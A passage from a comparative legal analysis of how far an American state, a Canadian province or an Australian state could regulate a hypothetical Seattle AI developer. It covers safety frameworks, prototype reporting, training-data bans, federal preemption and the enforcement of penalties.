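Australia's constitution also says that trade among the states must be "absolutely free". But since *Cole v. Whitfield* (1988), this has mainly prevented states from protecting their own businesses from competitors in other states. Tasmania had banned undersized crayfish, even those caught legally in South Australia. The High Court upheld the ban because it protected the crayfish population and gave Tasmanian sellers no advantage. In any case, Halyard could not easily use this rule, because sales from Seattle are not trade among Australian states.

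If Halyard sold its model in Victoria, the state could almost certainly require the company to have a safety framework and penalize it for violating that framework in Seattle. Victoria could probably also require reports on the unreleased prototype. The prototype's danger to Victorians would be a distant connection to the state, but Halyard also does business there, and the High Court has not required a close connection.

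The state would need to make clear where the law applies. Australian courts, like American ones, presume that a state legislature is concerned with matters inside the state. If a statute did not specify its territorial reach, as SB 53 does not, the courts might apply it only to models on sale in the state.

### Where the results would differ

The table compares the likely results for Halyard if its market were an American state, a Canadian province or an Australian state. The Canadian and Australian entries are predictions, because no court in either country has ruled on a law of this kind.

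| Rule | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for a model on sale there | Probably valid | Very probably valid | Almost certainly valid |
| Follow that framework in Seattle | Probably valid | Probably valid | Almost certainly valid |
| Report on a prototype that only staff use | Uncertain | Doubtful | Probably valid if the statute is clear |
| Ban certain training data in models on sale there | Could fail because of its cost | Probably valid | Probably valid |
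| Publish a framework despite having no link to the place | Invalid | Invalid | Invalid |

The three countries differ most on expensive rules, such as a ban on training data. In the United States, the cost of training a second model would be Halyard's best argument. A Canadian court would consider fairness to Halyard, but a company that chooses to sell in a province has a weak complaint about following its rules. An Australian court would have no general reason to weigh the cost, so Halyard would have to take its objection to legislators or stop selling there.

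Federal legislation would also affect provincial and state laws differently in the two countries. Under section 109 of Australia's constitution, federal law overrides an inconsistent state law. A state law can be inconsistent even when a company could obey both, if the federal parliament meant its own law to be the only one on the subject. Canadian courts generally let a stricter provincial law stand unless a company cannot obey both laws or the provincial one frustrates Parliament's purpose. If each national government required developers to report incidents within 15 days, a provincial deadline of 72 hours would probably still apply in Canada, while a similar state deadline might not apply in Australia.

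British Columbia or Victoria would have more trouble than New York collecting a penalty from Halyard, because a court in Washington State would treat the penalty as a foreign government's fine. If Halyard had no property in the province or state, the main threat would be losing its customers there. Clearview had already given up its Canadian customers when the orders came, and it was still fighting the orders in court five years later.
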